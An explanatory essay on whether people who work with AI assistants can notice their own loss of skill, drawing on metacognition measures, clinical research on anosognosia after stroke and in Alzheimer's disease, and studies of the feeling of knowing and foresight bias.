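# Can people notice their own loss of competence when they work alongside AI?

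## What it means to notice a lost skill

Many people now use AI assistants for part of their work, such as marking suspicious patches on scans, drafting contracts or writing code. They therefore practise those tasks less, and unpractised skills tend to fade, which psychologists call skill decay. Whether people notice this decay is a separate question. It matters in practice because a surgeon has to know she is rusty before she can decide to practise or ask a colleague to stand by, and without that knowledge she will operate as usual.

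Suppose a radiologist finds 85 of every 100 cancers on the mammograms she reads (the figures here are invented). Her hospital then buys an AI system that marks suspicious regions before she has looked for them herself, and with it she finds 93. After three years of working this way, she would find only 76 if someone switched the system off. Nobody does, so she and the hospital see only the 93.

For now, this example has to be hypothetical. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on clinicians' skill after exposure to AI, a study of colonoscopy in Poland.

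### Three judgments

If a colleague asks the radiologist how good she is at her job, she could be answering any of three questions:

- **How well did I do with the AI?** This concerns her assisted performance, and the right answer is 93.
- **How well would I do without it?** This concerns her unaided performance, and the right answer is 76.
- **Have I got worse?** She has, by nine cancers in every hundred.

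She can easily judge her assisted performance correctly from the hospital's statistics. But if she takes 93 as a measure of her own skill, or assumes she still reads at her old 85, she is wrong about her unaided performance.

Judging change is harder because it depends on two beliefs, one about present skill and one about past skill. If she correctly guesses that she would find 76 alone, but misremembers and thinks she was never any better, she won't notice that she has lost any skill. If she thinks she has slipped from 95 to 86 when she has really slipped from 85 to 76, she overestimates her skill at both times but gets the size of the loss right.

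In experiments, people have misjudged work they had just done with an AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. According to the summary in Koch's *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), participants beat the usual score by about 3 points but overestimated their own scores by about 4. People can judge their unaided performance much more accurately. In an online experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fraction arithmetic, most of them with a chatbot, and then took a test without it. On average, they predicted slightly lower scores than they got.

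Neither result is evidence of whether people can notice a change in their own skill. To test that, researchers need to know how good the same people were before they started relying on the AI.

### Losing a skill and never having had it

Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, define skills as learned behaviours, backed by relevant knowledge, that people carry out to accomplish a task. Arithmetic and flying an aeroplane are both skills. They distinguish skills from basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention, which change little even with deliberate training. Those abilities may therefore survive AI use better, so the worry about AI is mostly about skills.

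Cognitive offloading means using an external aid, such as a shopping list or a chatbot that solves equations, to reduce the mental work a task requires. Much offloading is harmless or useful because it frees attention for something else. It threatens a skill when a person hands over the work that maintains that skill.

Deskilling here means the decay of a person's skill that comes from handing work to a tool. The word has an older meaning in the study of labour, where it describes managers redesigning jobs so that they can hire cheaper, less skilled workers. For that reason, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) uses "skill erosion" instead.

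A trainee who has worked with AI from the first day may have no skill to lose, because she never acquired it. Some medical educators call this never-skilling. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, note that there is no direct evidence of it yet in clinical trainees. Never-skilling is not necessarily harmful. Surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard, for example, never learned to do the same operations without it and do not need to. Tsim and colleagues are more worried about "mis-skilling", in which a trainee absorbs the AI's mistakes as sound practice, because this feels like learning to the trainee.

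A radiologist with twenty years' experience can try to compare her current skill with her earlier skill. A trainee who never learned to read a scan alone has no earlier skill to compare with, so she can truthfully say she has not got worse. Tsim and colleagues argue on similar grounds that deskilling is the most visible of these failures, because assessments that once showed competence will later show the decline. But they will show it only if someone repeats them with the AI switched off.

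### Skill decay, automation bias and complacency

Suppose the radiologist misses a tumour that the AI also missed. She may have lost the ability to see it, but there are two other explanations, and people often don't distinguish between the three.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a system's suggestion over contrary evidence. For example, a radiologist might see a shadow on an image but dismiss it because the AI had not marked it. Complacency is assuming that all is well without checking. A complacent radiologist might never look at that corner of the image, because the system is usually right.

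Switching the AI off separates automation bias and complacency from skill decay, because the first two occur only when there is a system to rely on. A radiologist who missed a tumour while using the AI will find it on her own if her skill is intact, but will miss it again if her skill has decayed. An employer who slips known errors into the AI's output learns whether staff are checking it, but because the system is still on, does not learn how they would manage alone.

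The three can still contribute to one another. In the model of Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, growing reliance on automation makes workers and their organisation complacent. The workers then pay less attention to what they are doing and to keeping up their competence, and their skill erodes, so a radiologist who is complacent today may well be deskilled in a few years.

### Bias and discrimination in ten answers

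Researchers call a person's ongoing judgment of her own knowledge or performance *monitoring*. They assess it by *calibration*, or how closely confidence or predicted scores match actual results. For example, a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 60% of the days for which she gives a 60% chance of rain.

A small example shows that calibration leaves something out. The radiologist reads ten scans alone and, after each one, states how likely she is to be right, as a percentage. The table ranks the scans by her confidence.

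| Scan | Confidence | Was she right? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Yes |
| B | 90% | Yes |
| C | 90% | Yes |
| D | 85% | No |
| E | 80% | Yes |
| F | 80% | No |
| G | 75% | Yes |
| H | 70% | Yes |
| I | 70% | No |
| J | 65% | No |

*Bias* is the predicted score minus the actual score. Her confidence averages 80%, which amounts to predicting eight right out of ten. She got six. Her bias is 80 − 60 = +20 percentage points, and the plus sign means that she overestimates herself. (This has nothing to do with automation bias; the two fields happened to choose the same word.)

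*Discrimination* is how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. To measure it, we pair every right answer with every wrong one, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. Each pair scores a point if she was more confident of the right answer, and half a point if she was equally confident of both. The wrong answer on scan D scores 3 points, because she was surer of her right answers on A, B and C and less sure of the other three. Scan F scores 3.5, scan I 5.5 and scan J 6. The total is 18, and 18 ÷ 24 = 0.75. Statisticians call this figure the AUC, for "area under the curve", after a graph that yields the same number. It is the chance that she was more confident of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidence ratings would average 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

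Suppose she now takes 20 points off every rating. Her bias falls to zero, but her AUC stays at 0.75 because the order of the ratings has not changed. If she instead says "60%" for every scan, her bias is also zero but her AUC is 0.5, and her confidence doesn't help her decide which scans to show a colleague. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes the opposite case, someone who is badly overconfident but still rates every right answer above every wrong one. This person is right 60% of the time and gives 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one.

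A single question such as "Are your skills still sharp?" is a poor way to measure whether someone has noticed a lost skill. Fleming and Lau point out that one overall rating cannot separate bias from discrimination. A worker who rates herself too highly may be unable to tell her good work from her bad, or she may dislike giving herself low marks.

The AUC can fall simply because a person's skill has fallen. A radiologist reduced to pure guessing would be right only by luck, and she could not tell her lucky guesses from her unlucky ones by introspection. Her AUC would drop to 0.5 even if she judged herself as honestly and attentively as ever. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures of metacognition on large datasets and found that many depend strongly on how well people do the task. Rahnev tested batches of 50 to 400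 answers, and the measures were less noisy in the larger ones. Ten answers are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to assess anyone.

### Why the loss might go unnoticed

In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay...* (2024), the psychologist Brooke Macnamara and colleagues considered whether people who work with AI could lose skills, or fail to develop them, without noticing. They concluded that this may well happen, and the reasoning goes like this:

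1. People who stop using a skill get worse at it. Skills that consist mainly of thinking fade more than skills that consist mainly of movement.
2. A person can stop using part of a skill while still doing the job, as airline pilots do when the autopilot flies.
3. An AI assistant takes over more of the thinking than an autopilot does. It picks out patterns, estimates outcomes and often steers the user towards a particular action, so the user has less thinking left to practise and should lose more.
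4. Someone who gives up a task altogether knows that she has given it up. A surgeon who returns after two years in management expects to be rusty.
5. A surgeon who has operated every week with an AI assistant has no such gap to remember. She may have stopped choosing the technique or finding the anatomical landmarks for herself, but she stopped in the middle of operations that she did perform.
6. The operations go well. She takes the good results as a sign that her skills are intact and does not consider how she would have managed alone.

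This argument is theoretical. Macnamara and colleagues presented no data, and at the time they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. The claim about skill decay has since gained some support. Cash and colleagues, a group that includes Macnamara, now expect people who hand all the relevant thinking to AI to lose skill, but they still list AI's effect on people's knowledge of their own minds as an open question.

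The argument applies to our radiologist only if the AI replaces her thinking. Cash and colleagues observe that a student can have the AI submit the answer, review the AI's answer, or ask only how to approach the problem, and that these uses are likely to have different effects. A radiologist who writes down her own reading before she opens the AI's still gets daily practice. Her unaided skill must also have fallen by more than it ordinarily varies from month to month.

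The AI also has to be good enough to cover the loss. If it missed the same cancers that she has begun to miss, her assisted results would get worse and she could notice the problem there. A more accurate AI therefore makes her decline harder to notice.

She must also judge herself by the results she gets with the AI. In Koch's model, AI raises people's output much faster than their understanding, and people revise their opinion of themselves to match the output. The participants in Maier and colleagues' experiment did this little, if at all, since they slightly underrated themselves. But their task, fraction arithmetic with a chatbot, is an easy case because the chatbot gave solutions only on explicit request, so participants could keep track of which answers were not their own. A radiologist who opens a scan with the suspicious regions already marked cannot easily tell which of them she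 would have found herself.

Finally, people may not notice the loss until they have to work without the tool, such as on a day when the system is down. At the accounting firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied, staff had relied for years on software that automated part of their work. When the firm replaced it with a less automated program, the accountants found that they could no longer carry out one of their own accounting processes. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues concluded that both workers and managers may fail to acknowledge this kind of erosion. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) notes that the old software was not AI, so the case supports the argument by analogy.

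People might also infer their own loss of skill from general knowledge. A doctor who has read about deskilling could reason that she is probably affected, even if she feels sharp. The American Medical Association's (AMA) *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports that in a 2026 AMA survey, 88% of physicians had at least some concern about skill loss from AI, and 70% were concerned about today's students and residents. Only 28% were concerned about themselves, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*. They may be right to worry less about themselves if most of them trained long ago and use AI lightly. The figure also seems to depend heavily on who asks and how. Scientific American cites another survey from the same year in which 77% of physicians worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. Worry is weak evidence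 of awareness until somebody tests how well the same doctors work without AI.

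## Patients who do not perceive their own deficits

People can lose abilities much more obvious than reading scans without noticing. A stroke in the right half of the brain often paralyses the left side of the body (hemiplegia). Some of these patients say that they can raise the paralysed arm, walk or climb stairs. In 1914 the French neurologist Joseph Babinski described two of them and named the condition anosognosia, from the Greek for "without knowledge of disease". *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* quotes his description of patients who "were unaware of or seemed to be unaware" of their paralysis. Babinski thought that some patients might be denying a paralysis they knew about.

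*Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* cites a much earlier case, described by the Roman philosopher Seneca, of a woman who had gone blind and kept asking her keeper to take her elsewhere because, she said, the house was dark. Since Babinski, neurologists have extended the term to patients who do not notice that they have lost part of their vision, language or memory, including many people with Alzheimer's disease. The condition varies in severity. Some patients admit that they are paralysed but show no concern about it. Others do not acknowledge the paralysis even when they fail to clap their hands in front of a doctor, and a few claim to have made movements that never happened.

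A patient can be unaware of one deficit and aware of another. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (Gainotti, 2023) cites a study by Jehkonen and colleagues of 57 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Ten knew that their left side was weak but not that they had spatial neglect, a tendency to ignore whatever is on their left. Two others knew about the neglect but not the weakness.

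### How clinicians measure awareness

Clinicians have three standard methods of assessing such patients, and the simplest is an interview. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) describes a four-point scale that Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986. A patient scores 0 if she mentions the paralysis when the doctor asks a general question about her health, and 1 if she mentions it only when the doctor asks about the strength of her limbs. She scores 2 if she admits it only after the doctor has demonstrated it, and 3 if she never admits it. The score can understate a patient's awareness if she knows she is paralysed but talks about her pain first, or overstate it if she has sat through the interview several times and learned what the doctor expects to hear.

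A second method compares the patient's opinion with someone else's. *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases* identifies this as the most common approach in research on traumatic brain injury. *The Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale* describes one example, the Patient Competency Rating Scale, in which the patient and a relative independently answer 30 questions about how well the patient copes with various situations. Researchers subtract the relative's ratings from the patient's, and a large positive difference indicates poor awareness. This works only if the relative has seen the patient try to cope with those situations. The method would be hard to adapt to workplaces because a radiologist's colleagues, for example, have seen only the work she does with the AI.

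The third method is to have patients predict how well they will do on a test and then take it. The difference between the prediction and the result is the bias from the ten-scan example, and the method uses no one's opinion except the patient's.

Most of these measures concern the patient's present ability, but a test by Marcel and colleagues, also in the review by Beccherle and colleagues, comes close to measuring whether patients think they have got worse. Patients rate how well they can do something, such as tying a knot, compared with their normal ability, from zero (not at all) to ten (as well as usual).

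### Why the prevalence figures vary

Estimates of how many stroke patients are unaware of their deficits vary widely. *The neurological implications of metacognition* gives a rate of 10–18% for acute stroke patients with weakness on one side, while Beccherle and colleagues give 15–54% for patients with hemiplegia after damage to the right hemisphere. Timing explains part of the spread, because many patients recover their awareness within weeks or months. Gainotti cites research in which the rate fell from 44% to 20% as time passed after the injury. But estimates from acute hospitals alone range from 8% to 34%, so timing cannot explain all of it.

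The measured rate of anosognosia also depends on the method. Damage to the left hemisphere often impairs speech, so interviews can miss anosognosia in these patients. When researchers used drawings of everyday actions and asked 33 patients with left-hemisphere damage to rate how well they could perform them, 40% showed signs of anosognosia.

Estimates of how many Alzheimer's patients are unaware of their deficits vary widely. *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* gives a range of 20% to 80%, and *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* gives 40% to 91%. The second review attributes the variation mainly to the severity of the dementia. The method also differed between studies. The three with figures near 40% all used the same questionnaire, which compares the patient's answers with an informant's, while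 a study that used a semi-structured interview got a higher figure. A single percentage therefore means little without the test, the stage of the illness and the cut-off.

### Three levels of awareness

A yes-or-no diagnosis also hides differences in what patients know. In 1989 Crosson and colleagues, who worked on rehabilitation after head injury, distinguished three levels:

- **Intellectual awareness** is knowing that one has a deficit.
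- **Emergent awareness** is noticing the deficit when it causes a problem.
- **Anticipatory awareness** is foreseeing that the deficit will cause a problem, which lets the person plan around it.

A patient with only intellectual awareness can say that she has had a stroke and still insist, after failing to lift her arm, that she can lift it. A patient with emergent awareness notices that she can't lift it each time she tries. Only anticipatory awareness keeps her from getting out of bed without help. Similarly, a radiologist with only emergent awareness would not discover that her skills have declined until the day the AI is down, whereas anticipatory awareness would lead her to arrange for a second reader beforehand.

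Toglia and Kirk later simplified the scheme. In their model, which *Understanding the Barriers of Implementing a Self-Awareness Assessment in Occupational Therapy Practice* summarises, people bring knowledge about themselves to a task and separately monitor how the task is going. An experiment with stroke patients showed that this knowledge can differ from what people notice during the task.

### Does trying the task correct the patient?

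Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, tested 26 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and paralysed left sides. Eleven had anosognosia and fifteen did not. Each patient had to do something that takes two hands, such as putting on gloves or buttoning a shirt, and rated it from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("extremely well") three times:

1. Before trying, the patient forecast how well she would do.
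2. She tried for up to a minute and then rated how well she had done.
3. Immediately afterwards she forecast again how well she could do it in her current state.

None of the patients could do any of the tasks, so the correct answer was always 0. Each patient had one task with the object 30 cm to the right of the body's midline and another with it 30 cm to the left, where patients with neglect pay less attention.

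As expected, the patients with anosognosia began with much higher forecasts than the others. After trying, most recognised that they had failed, about equally well whether the object was on the left or the right. In their second forecasts, eight of the eleven raised their estimates again for objects on the left. Only three did so for objects on the right, where most stayed close to what they had just observed. One patient told the researchers, "I know I can put on gloves by myself", and explained that it had simply not worked that time and would be no problem at home.

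So trying the task corrected most patients' opinion of the attempt, but on the left it often failed to correct their opinion of their ability. To describe how much a patient learned from failing, Kirsch and colleagues used this formula:

new forecast = first forecast + (rating after trying − first forecast) ÷ (1 + ν)

Here ν is the patient's score on standard tests of neglect. Suppose a patient forecasts 8 and, after failing, rates the attempt at 1. If ν is 0, the formula predicts a new forecast of 1, the same as her rating of the attempt. If ν is 1, it predicts 4.5, and if ν is 6, it predicts 7, close to her original forecast. A rival formula weighted the two ratings by how confident the patient was in each. On the left side, the neglect formula came closer to the patients' actual answers.

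The study was small, with eleven anosognosic patients and one task on each side, and the difference between the sides was only just statistically significant. Neglect cannot be the whole explanation, because the patients' first forecasts were too high on both sides. Gainotti (2026) also points out in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* that patients still deny their weakness when someone moves the paralysed limb to the side they attend to.

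### A comparator that misses the mismatch

Some explanations start from how people normally know that they have moved. When someone decides to reach for a cup, her brain sends a command to the arm and uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel and look like. A mechanism called a comparator then checks the prediction against what she actually feels and sees. Her brain corrects small mismatches without her noticing, but when a mismatch is large, she realises that something has gone wrong.

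Patients with anosognosia still seem to intend and predict movements of a paralysed limb. In an experiment by Garbarini and colleagues, patients tried to draw lines with the healthy hand and circles with the paralysed one. The paralysed hand did not move, but the lines bent into ovals, so the patients' brains must have been planning the circles. The patients apparently mistake the predicted movement for a real one.

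It is less clear why the mismatch goes unnoticed. In *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*, Preston and Newport (2014) set out three possibilities. The patient may ignore the mismatch, the comparator may be broken, or the threshold at which a mismatch becomes conscious may have risen. They object to the second because awareness often returns after a few weeks, which is hard to explain if the stroke has destroyed the comparator. They also describe a patient, GG, who was unaware of errors even in his healthy arm. When they distorted what he saw of his reaches, he never reported noticing anything wrong, but he made crude corrections, so his comparator must have been registering the errors to some extent.

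To test the threshold idea, Preston and Newport studied 22 healthy people, who moved a cursor towards a target without seeing their hand. In one condition they first practised with a cursor that veered off by a random 2 to 10 degrees, and in the other they practised with an accurate cursor. They then made 56 more reaches and said after each whether the cursor had shown their own movement or one altered by the computer. They called 68.7% of the movements their own after practising with the veering cursor, compared with 62.9% after practising with the accurate one.

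Preston and Newport interpret this as a raised threshold, but the increase did not differ reliably between altered and unaltered movements. The participants may have become more inclined to say "mine" without becoming worse at telling the two kinds apart. In the terms of the ten-scan example, their bias would have changed but not their discrimination.

The comparator account also only partly fits the experiment by Kirsch and colleagues. Most of their patients registered the failed attempt, so something later in the process must have stopped them from concluding that they had a deficit.

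### A self-image that is out of date

The leading explanation for why people with Alzheimer's disease do not perceive their own deficits involves memory. Agnew and Morris proposed the Cognitive Awareness Model in 1998, and Morris, Mograbi and others have developed it since. In the model, each person has a "personal database", a store of self-knowledge that includes what they are good at. *Multi-modal Neuroimaging Phenotyping of Mnemonic Anosognosia in the Aging Brain* describes a comparator that checks new performance against this database. If the two disagree, the person becomes aware of the mismatch and the database is updated.

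Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, distinguish three ways patients can fail to perceive their own deficits. In primary anosognosia, broken connections keep information from reaching the parts of the system that need it. In executive anosognosia, the patient cannot properly monitor and evaluate her performance. In mnemonic anosognosia, she can evaluate her performance, but the result is never added to her stored knowledge of herself, so she goes on describing the person she used to be. Mograbi and colleagues called this the "petrified self", a metaphor for an outdated self-image. They did not mean that people with dementia cannot change.

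The best evidence for the mnemonic version is how patients' estimates change over time. In a 2010 study by Stewart and colleagues, patients with Alzheimer's disease judged their memory more accurately after taking a test than before it. An hour later, their estimates were as inaccurate as before the test, because they could evaluate their performance but could not retain the evaluation. In another study, memory training improved patients' scores, but they still overestimated how well they would do.

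However, monitoring is not always intact. Lenzoni and colleagues also review studies in which patients judged individual answers poorly, and brain scans that link anosognosia to the frontal lobes as well as to memory regions. Forgetting is unlikely to explain what Kirsch and colleagues saw, because their patients gave the second forecast straight after rating the failed attempt.

### Patients who may not want to know

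Babinski noticed that some of the patients who seemed to ignore their paralysis had for years been very afraid of becoming paralysed. In 1955 Weinstein and Kahn developed this into a theory of "denial of illness", in which patients adapt to the stress of a disability by behaving as if it did not exist. Turnbull and Solms later suggested that the stroke damages a system for regulating emotion, which leaves patients unable to bear knowing about their disability.

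Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran told one patient that they would inject his left arm, which was already paralysed, with an anaesthetic that would paralyse it for a few minutes. The syringe held only salt water, but after the injection he reported that the arm was not moving. The same trick did not work on his healthy right arm. He could apparently admit the paralysis once he had a harmless explanation for it. Gainotti describes another patient whose awareness improved when he watched himself on video, but who found this so distressing that he tried to avoid further sessions.

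Other results fit the theory less well. In one experiment, negative comments such as "That is incorrect" improved patients' awareness, while praise had no effect. This shows that emotion influences awareness, but one might expect criticism to make a defensive patient more defensive. The theory also does not easily explain why Jehkonen's ten patients acknowledged the weakness on their left side but were unaware of their neglect, since the weakness was presumably more frightening.

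Most researchers now think that several mechanisms contribute, in proportions that differ between patients.

### Healthy people who use AI

Nobody appears to have applied the concept of anosognosia to people who use AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists terms that writers on the subject have coined, including "intuition rust", "cognitive debt" and "cognitive surrender". These describe lost skill or excessive reliance, but none refers specifically to people's failure to notice the problem.

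The closest claim comes from a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), they concluded that people who work with an AI can lose knowledge that the AI lacks, and are "unaware about this". But people might stop using such knowledge in joint decisions and still have it when they work alone. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews surveys that associate heavier AI use with weaker critical thinking, but notes that surveys taken at a single point in time do not establish that anyone's skill has declined. They also do not show whether people know about a decline.

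The outdated self-image is the clinical finding that applies most easily to people who work with AI. A radiologist who wrongly assumes that she still reads scans as well as ever is relying on old information, much as a patient with Alzheimer's disease does. But her memory works, and she has simply received no new information about her skill. If she took a test without the AI and saw the result, she should still remember it a week later, though she might explain away a poor score as a bad day, as Kirsch's patient explained away the gloves.

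People who work with AI may also lack error signals, though for a different reason. The patient fails to register that her arm stays still, even though it is in plain view. The radiologist has no error to register, because the AI marks the tumour before she has had a chance to miss it. Her position resembles errorless learning, a type of rehabilitation in which a therapist steps in to prevent mistakes. *Comparison of error-based and errorless learning*, the plan for a trial with brain-injured patients, predicts that only training that lets people make mistakes will make them more aware of their deficits. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* is consistent with this prediction. By Gainotti's account, treatments in which patients observed and corrected their own errors brought more lasting improvement than treatments aimed at neglect.

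To notice a loss of skill, the radiologist would have to read scans without the AI and then have someone tell her what she had missed. Switching off the AI would not be enough, because a missed tumour looks like a normal scan to the person who missed it, whereas a patient can see that the glove is not on her hand.

The patients had brain lesions or a degenerative disease that impaired how they registered, evaluated or remembered their own performance, and as far as anyone knows, using an AI assistant causes no comparable damage. The experiments on denial also involved patients with brain damage, so they provide little evidence about whether a healthy professional would avoid finding out that she had got worse, even if she had reasons to. The patients' losses were also larger than the radiologist's. Kirsch's patients had lost the use of an arm, whereas the radiologist now detects nine fewer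 cancers in every hundred than she did three years ago, a decline that a person with good self-awareness could easily overlook.

*Modulating the default mode network with deep TMS* treats anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease as a severe failure of self-evaluation, and suggests that experiments might detect milder forms, for instance by comparing people's confidence with their accuracy. That is a reason to use the clinical measures with healthy workers, but the results would need careful interpretation because healthy people misjudge themselves anyway. In a small study by Graham and colleagues, summarised in *Awareness of the condition in people living with dementia*, 31% of the participants without dementia did worse on a test than they estimated after taking it.

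## Feeling of knowing when the answer is within reach

Healthy people also misjudge what they know, and psychologists have studied this since the 1960s. Much of the research concerns the *feeling of knowing*, the sense that one could answer a question one cannot answer at the moment, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue. People rely on this feeling to decide whether to keep searching their memory or look the answer up.

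### Hart's procedure

It is hard to check whether a feeling of knowing is right, because the person has just failed to give the answer. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, got round this in three steps:

1. Participants tried to recall the answers to a set of questions.
2. For each question they could not answer, they judged whether they would recognise the answer if they saw it.
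3. They took a multiple-choice test on those questions.

In an example from Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), the choices for a question about the solar system were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Someone who cannot recall the word "Jupiter" may still pick it out of the four, which shows that she already had some knowledge of the answer.

Hart's two experiments were small, with 22 and 16 participants, but in both, people predicted fairly well which answers they would recognise. According to Koriat (1995), many later studies have found the same.

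Researchers often score these predictions with a statistic called gamma, the measure given in the HED Task Catalog's *Feeling-of-Knowing Task*. In an invented example, a participant fails to recall six answers, rates her feeling of knowing for each from 1 to 6, and then takes the multiple-choice test.

| Question | Feeling of knowing | Did she recognise the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Yes |
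| 2 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | No |
| 6 | 1 | No |

As with the AUC, we pair every answer she recognised with every answer she did not, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. In seven of them she gave the higher rating to the answer she recognised. In one pair, questions 4 and 3, she had it the wrong way round. She rated questions 2 and 3 equally, and gamma leaves ties out:

gamma = (right order − wrong order) ÷ (right order + wrong order) = (7 − 1) ÷ (7 + 1) = 0.75

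Gamma is 1 for perfect ratings and averages 0 for random ones, whereas chance on the AUC is 0.5. The radiologist's ten scans, which had an AUC of 0.75, have a gamma of 0.55. Like the AUC, gamma measures discrimination but not bias.

Nelson and colleagues found that the feeling of knowing also predicts how well people relearn the answers they could not recall. For questions they left blank, people with a stronger feeling of knowing searched their memory for longer before giving up. When they had guessed a wrong answer instead, this relationship disappeared or reversed.

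### What the feeling is based on

Most researchers now believe that when people feel they know an answer they can't yet retrieve, they infer from other cues that it is in memory rather than detecting it directly.

Lynne Reder and Janet Metcalfe argued that one such cue is how familiar the question seems. Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems and decide very quickly, for each one, whether to retrieve the answer from memory or work it out. Later, some problems combined familiar numbers with a different operation, so someone who had practised 23 × 17 might see 23 + 17. People often chose to retrieve the answers to these problems, although they had never learned them. Metcalfe and colleagues found that repeating a cue word could raise the feeling of knowing without improving memory for the word paired with it.

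In 1993, Asher Koriat proposed that the cue is instead the amount of information that comes to mind. His participants memorised strings of four letters, later recalled as many letters as they could, and rated their feeling of knowing for the whole string. The more letters they produced, the stronger the feeling, whether the letters were right or wrong. On this account, the feeling is usually accurate only because most of what comes to mind is correct. The feeling should mislead people when a question brings a lot of wrong information to mind. For example, someone who is asked to name the capital of Australia may think of a lot about Sydney and feel sure she knows the answer.

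The two accounts are compatible, since a question can seem familiar at once while partial information takes time to collect. Both also suggest how people might keep a feeling of knowing after losing the knowledge. For example, a hospital doctor who has let software calculate drug doses for several years still meets the same drugs and the same kinds of patient every day. A question about a dose will therefore seem familiar, and she will remember many doses that the software produced. She may well feel that she could work out the right one herself. This prediction comes from laboratory work on memory and would need testing on people who could once do the calculation.

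### Judging with the answer in view

In Hart's procedure, people judge their knowledge when they don't have the answer, whereas students usually judge theirs with the textbook open. A *judgment of learning* is a prediction, made during or after study, of how well one will do on a later test. Koriat and Bjork (2005), in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One’s Knowledge During Study*, argued that seeing the answer can distort this prediction. To predict her score accurately, a student has to imagine facing the question without knowing what she now knows.

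In other settings, too, people are bad at judging how hard a problem is for someone without the answer. Koriat and Bjork cite an experiment in which participants tapped out the rhythms of well-known songs and expected listeners to identify about half of them. The listeners identified less than 3% of the songs. In another experiment, people judged how difficult anagrams would be for others. They were quite good at this after solving an anagram themselves, but much worse if they had the solution in front of them.

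Koriat and Bjork tested the idea with pairs of words. In their second experiment, 20 students saw 48 pairs for five seconds each. As soon as a pair disappeared, they estimated the chance that they would recall the second word when shown the first in a test shortly afterwards. Some pairs had a strong association in only one direction. When asked for the first word that comes to mind, 72% of people say "cats" after hearing "kittens", but only 2% say "kittens" after hearing "cats".

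| Type of pair | Predicted recall | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, such as kittens–cats | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| Backward, such as cats–kittens | 75.7% | 60.3% |
| Unrelated | 37.3% | 24.3% |

The students' predictions for the forward pairs were almost perfect. They expected to do nearly as well on the backward pairs, but overestimated their recall by about 15 points. With both words on the screen, "cats" and "kittens" obviously belong together. On the test, the students saw only "cats", which brings other words to mind first. A third experiment found the same overestimation for pairs such as "bed" and "night", which seem related when people see them together, although nobody had paired them in free-association tests.

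Koriat and Bjork stress that judgments of learning are not generally overconfident, and the results for the forward pairs support this, because the students had seen those answers too. The illusion depends on an answer that seems obvious once seen but would not easily have come to mind.

Many answers from an AI assistant are easier to recognise than to think of. For example, haemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body absorbs too much iron, often causes tiredness and aching joints. A doctor who reads an AI's suggestion of haemochromatosis can see at once that it fits her patient, but the symptoms alone would have made her think of a dozen more common conditions. The disease brings the symptoms to mind more easily than the reverse, just as "kittens" makes people think of "cats" more often than "cats" makes them think of "kittens". If she asks herself whether she would have made the diagnosis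 alone, she may be too ready to say yes. Her judgment should be about right for a common condition such as flu, which she would probably have thought of anyway.

The students predicted how well they would remember pairs they had just studied, whereas the doctor is judging whether she would have reached a conclusion she has already seen. Her error would be closer to *hindsight bias*, people's tendency to overestimate how much they knew before they learned the answer. Koriat and Bjork call their own effect *foresight bias*. They suspect that the two biases have a common cause but have not shown it.

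*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) covers 500 conversations between university students and AI tools, some of which their teachers had designed to ask guiding questions. The students mainly wanted answers, and when a tool was part of the course, they often pasted in assignment questions word for word. So students frequently do study with a finished answer on the screen. But Kobler and colleagues did not ask these students to predict a test score. They cite Koriat and Bjork's 2005 experiments for the claim that students mistake ease for understanding, which is broader than experiments with word pairs can support.

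The illusion can be reduced. Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky had found earlier that people predict their recall much better if they wait a while after studying and then see only the first word of each pair. Waiting does not have this benefit if they see both words. Koriat and Bjork later found, in *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied by manipulations*, that foresight bias also shrinks after people have taken a test. Someone who works with an AI could do the equivalent by returning to the problem later with the AI's answer hidden and trying to solve it before judging whether she can.

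### Searching the internet

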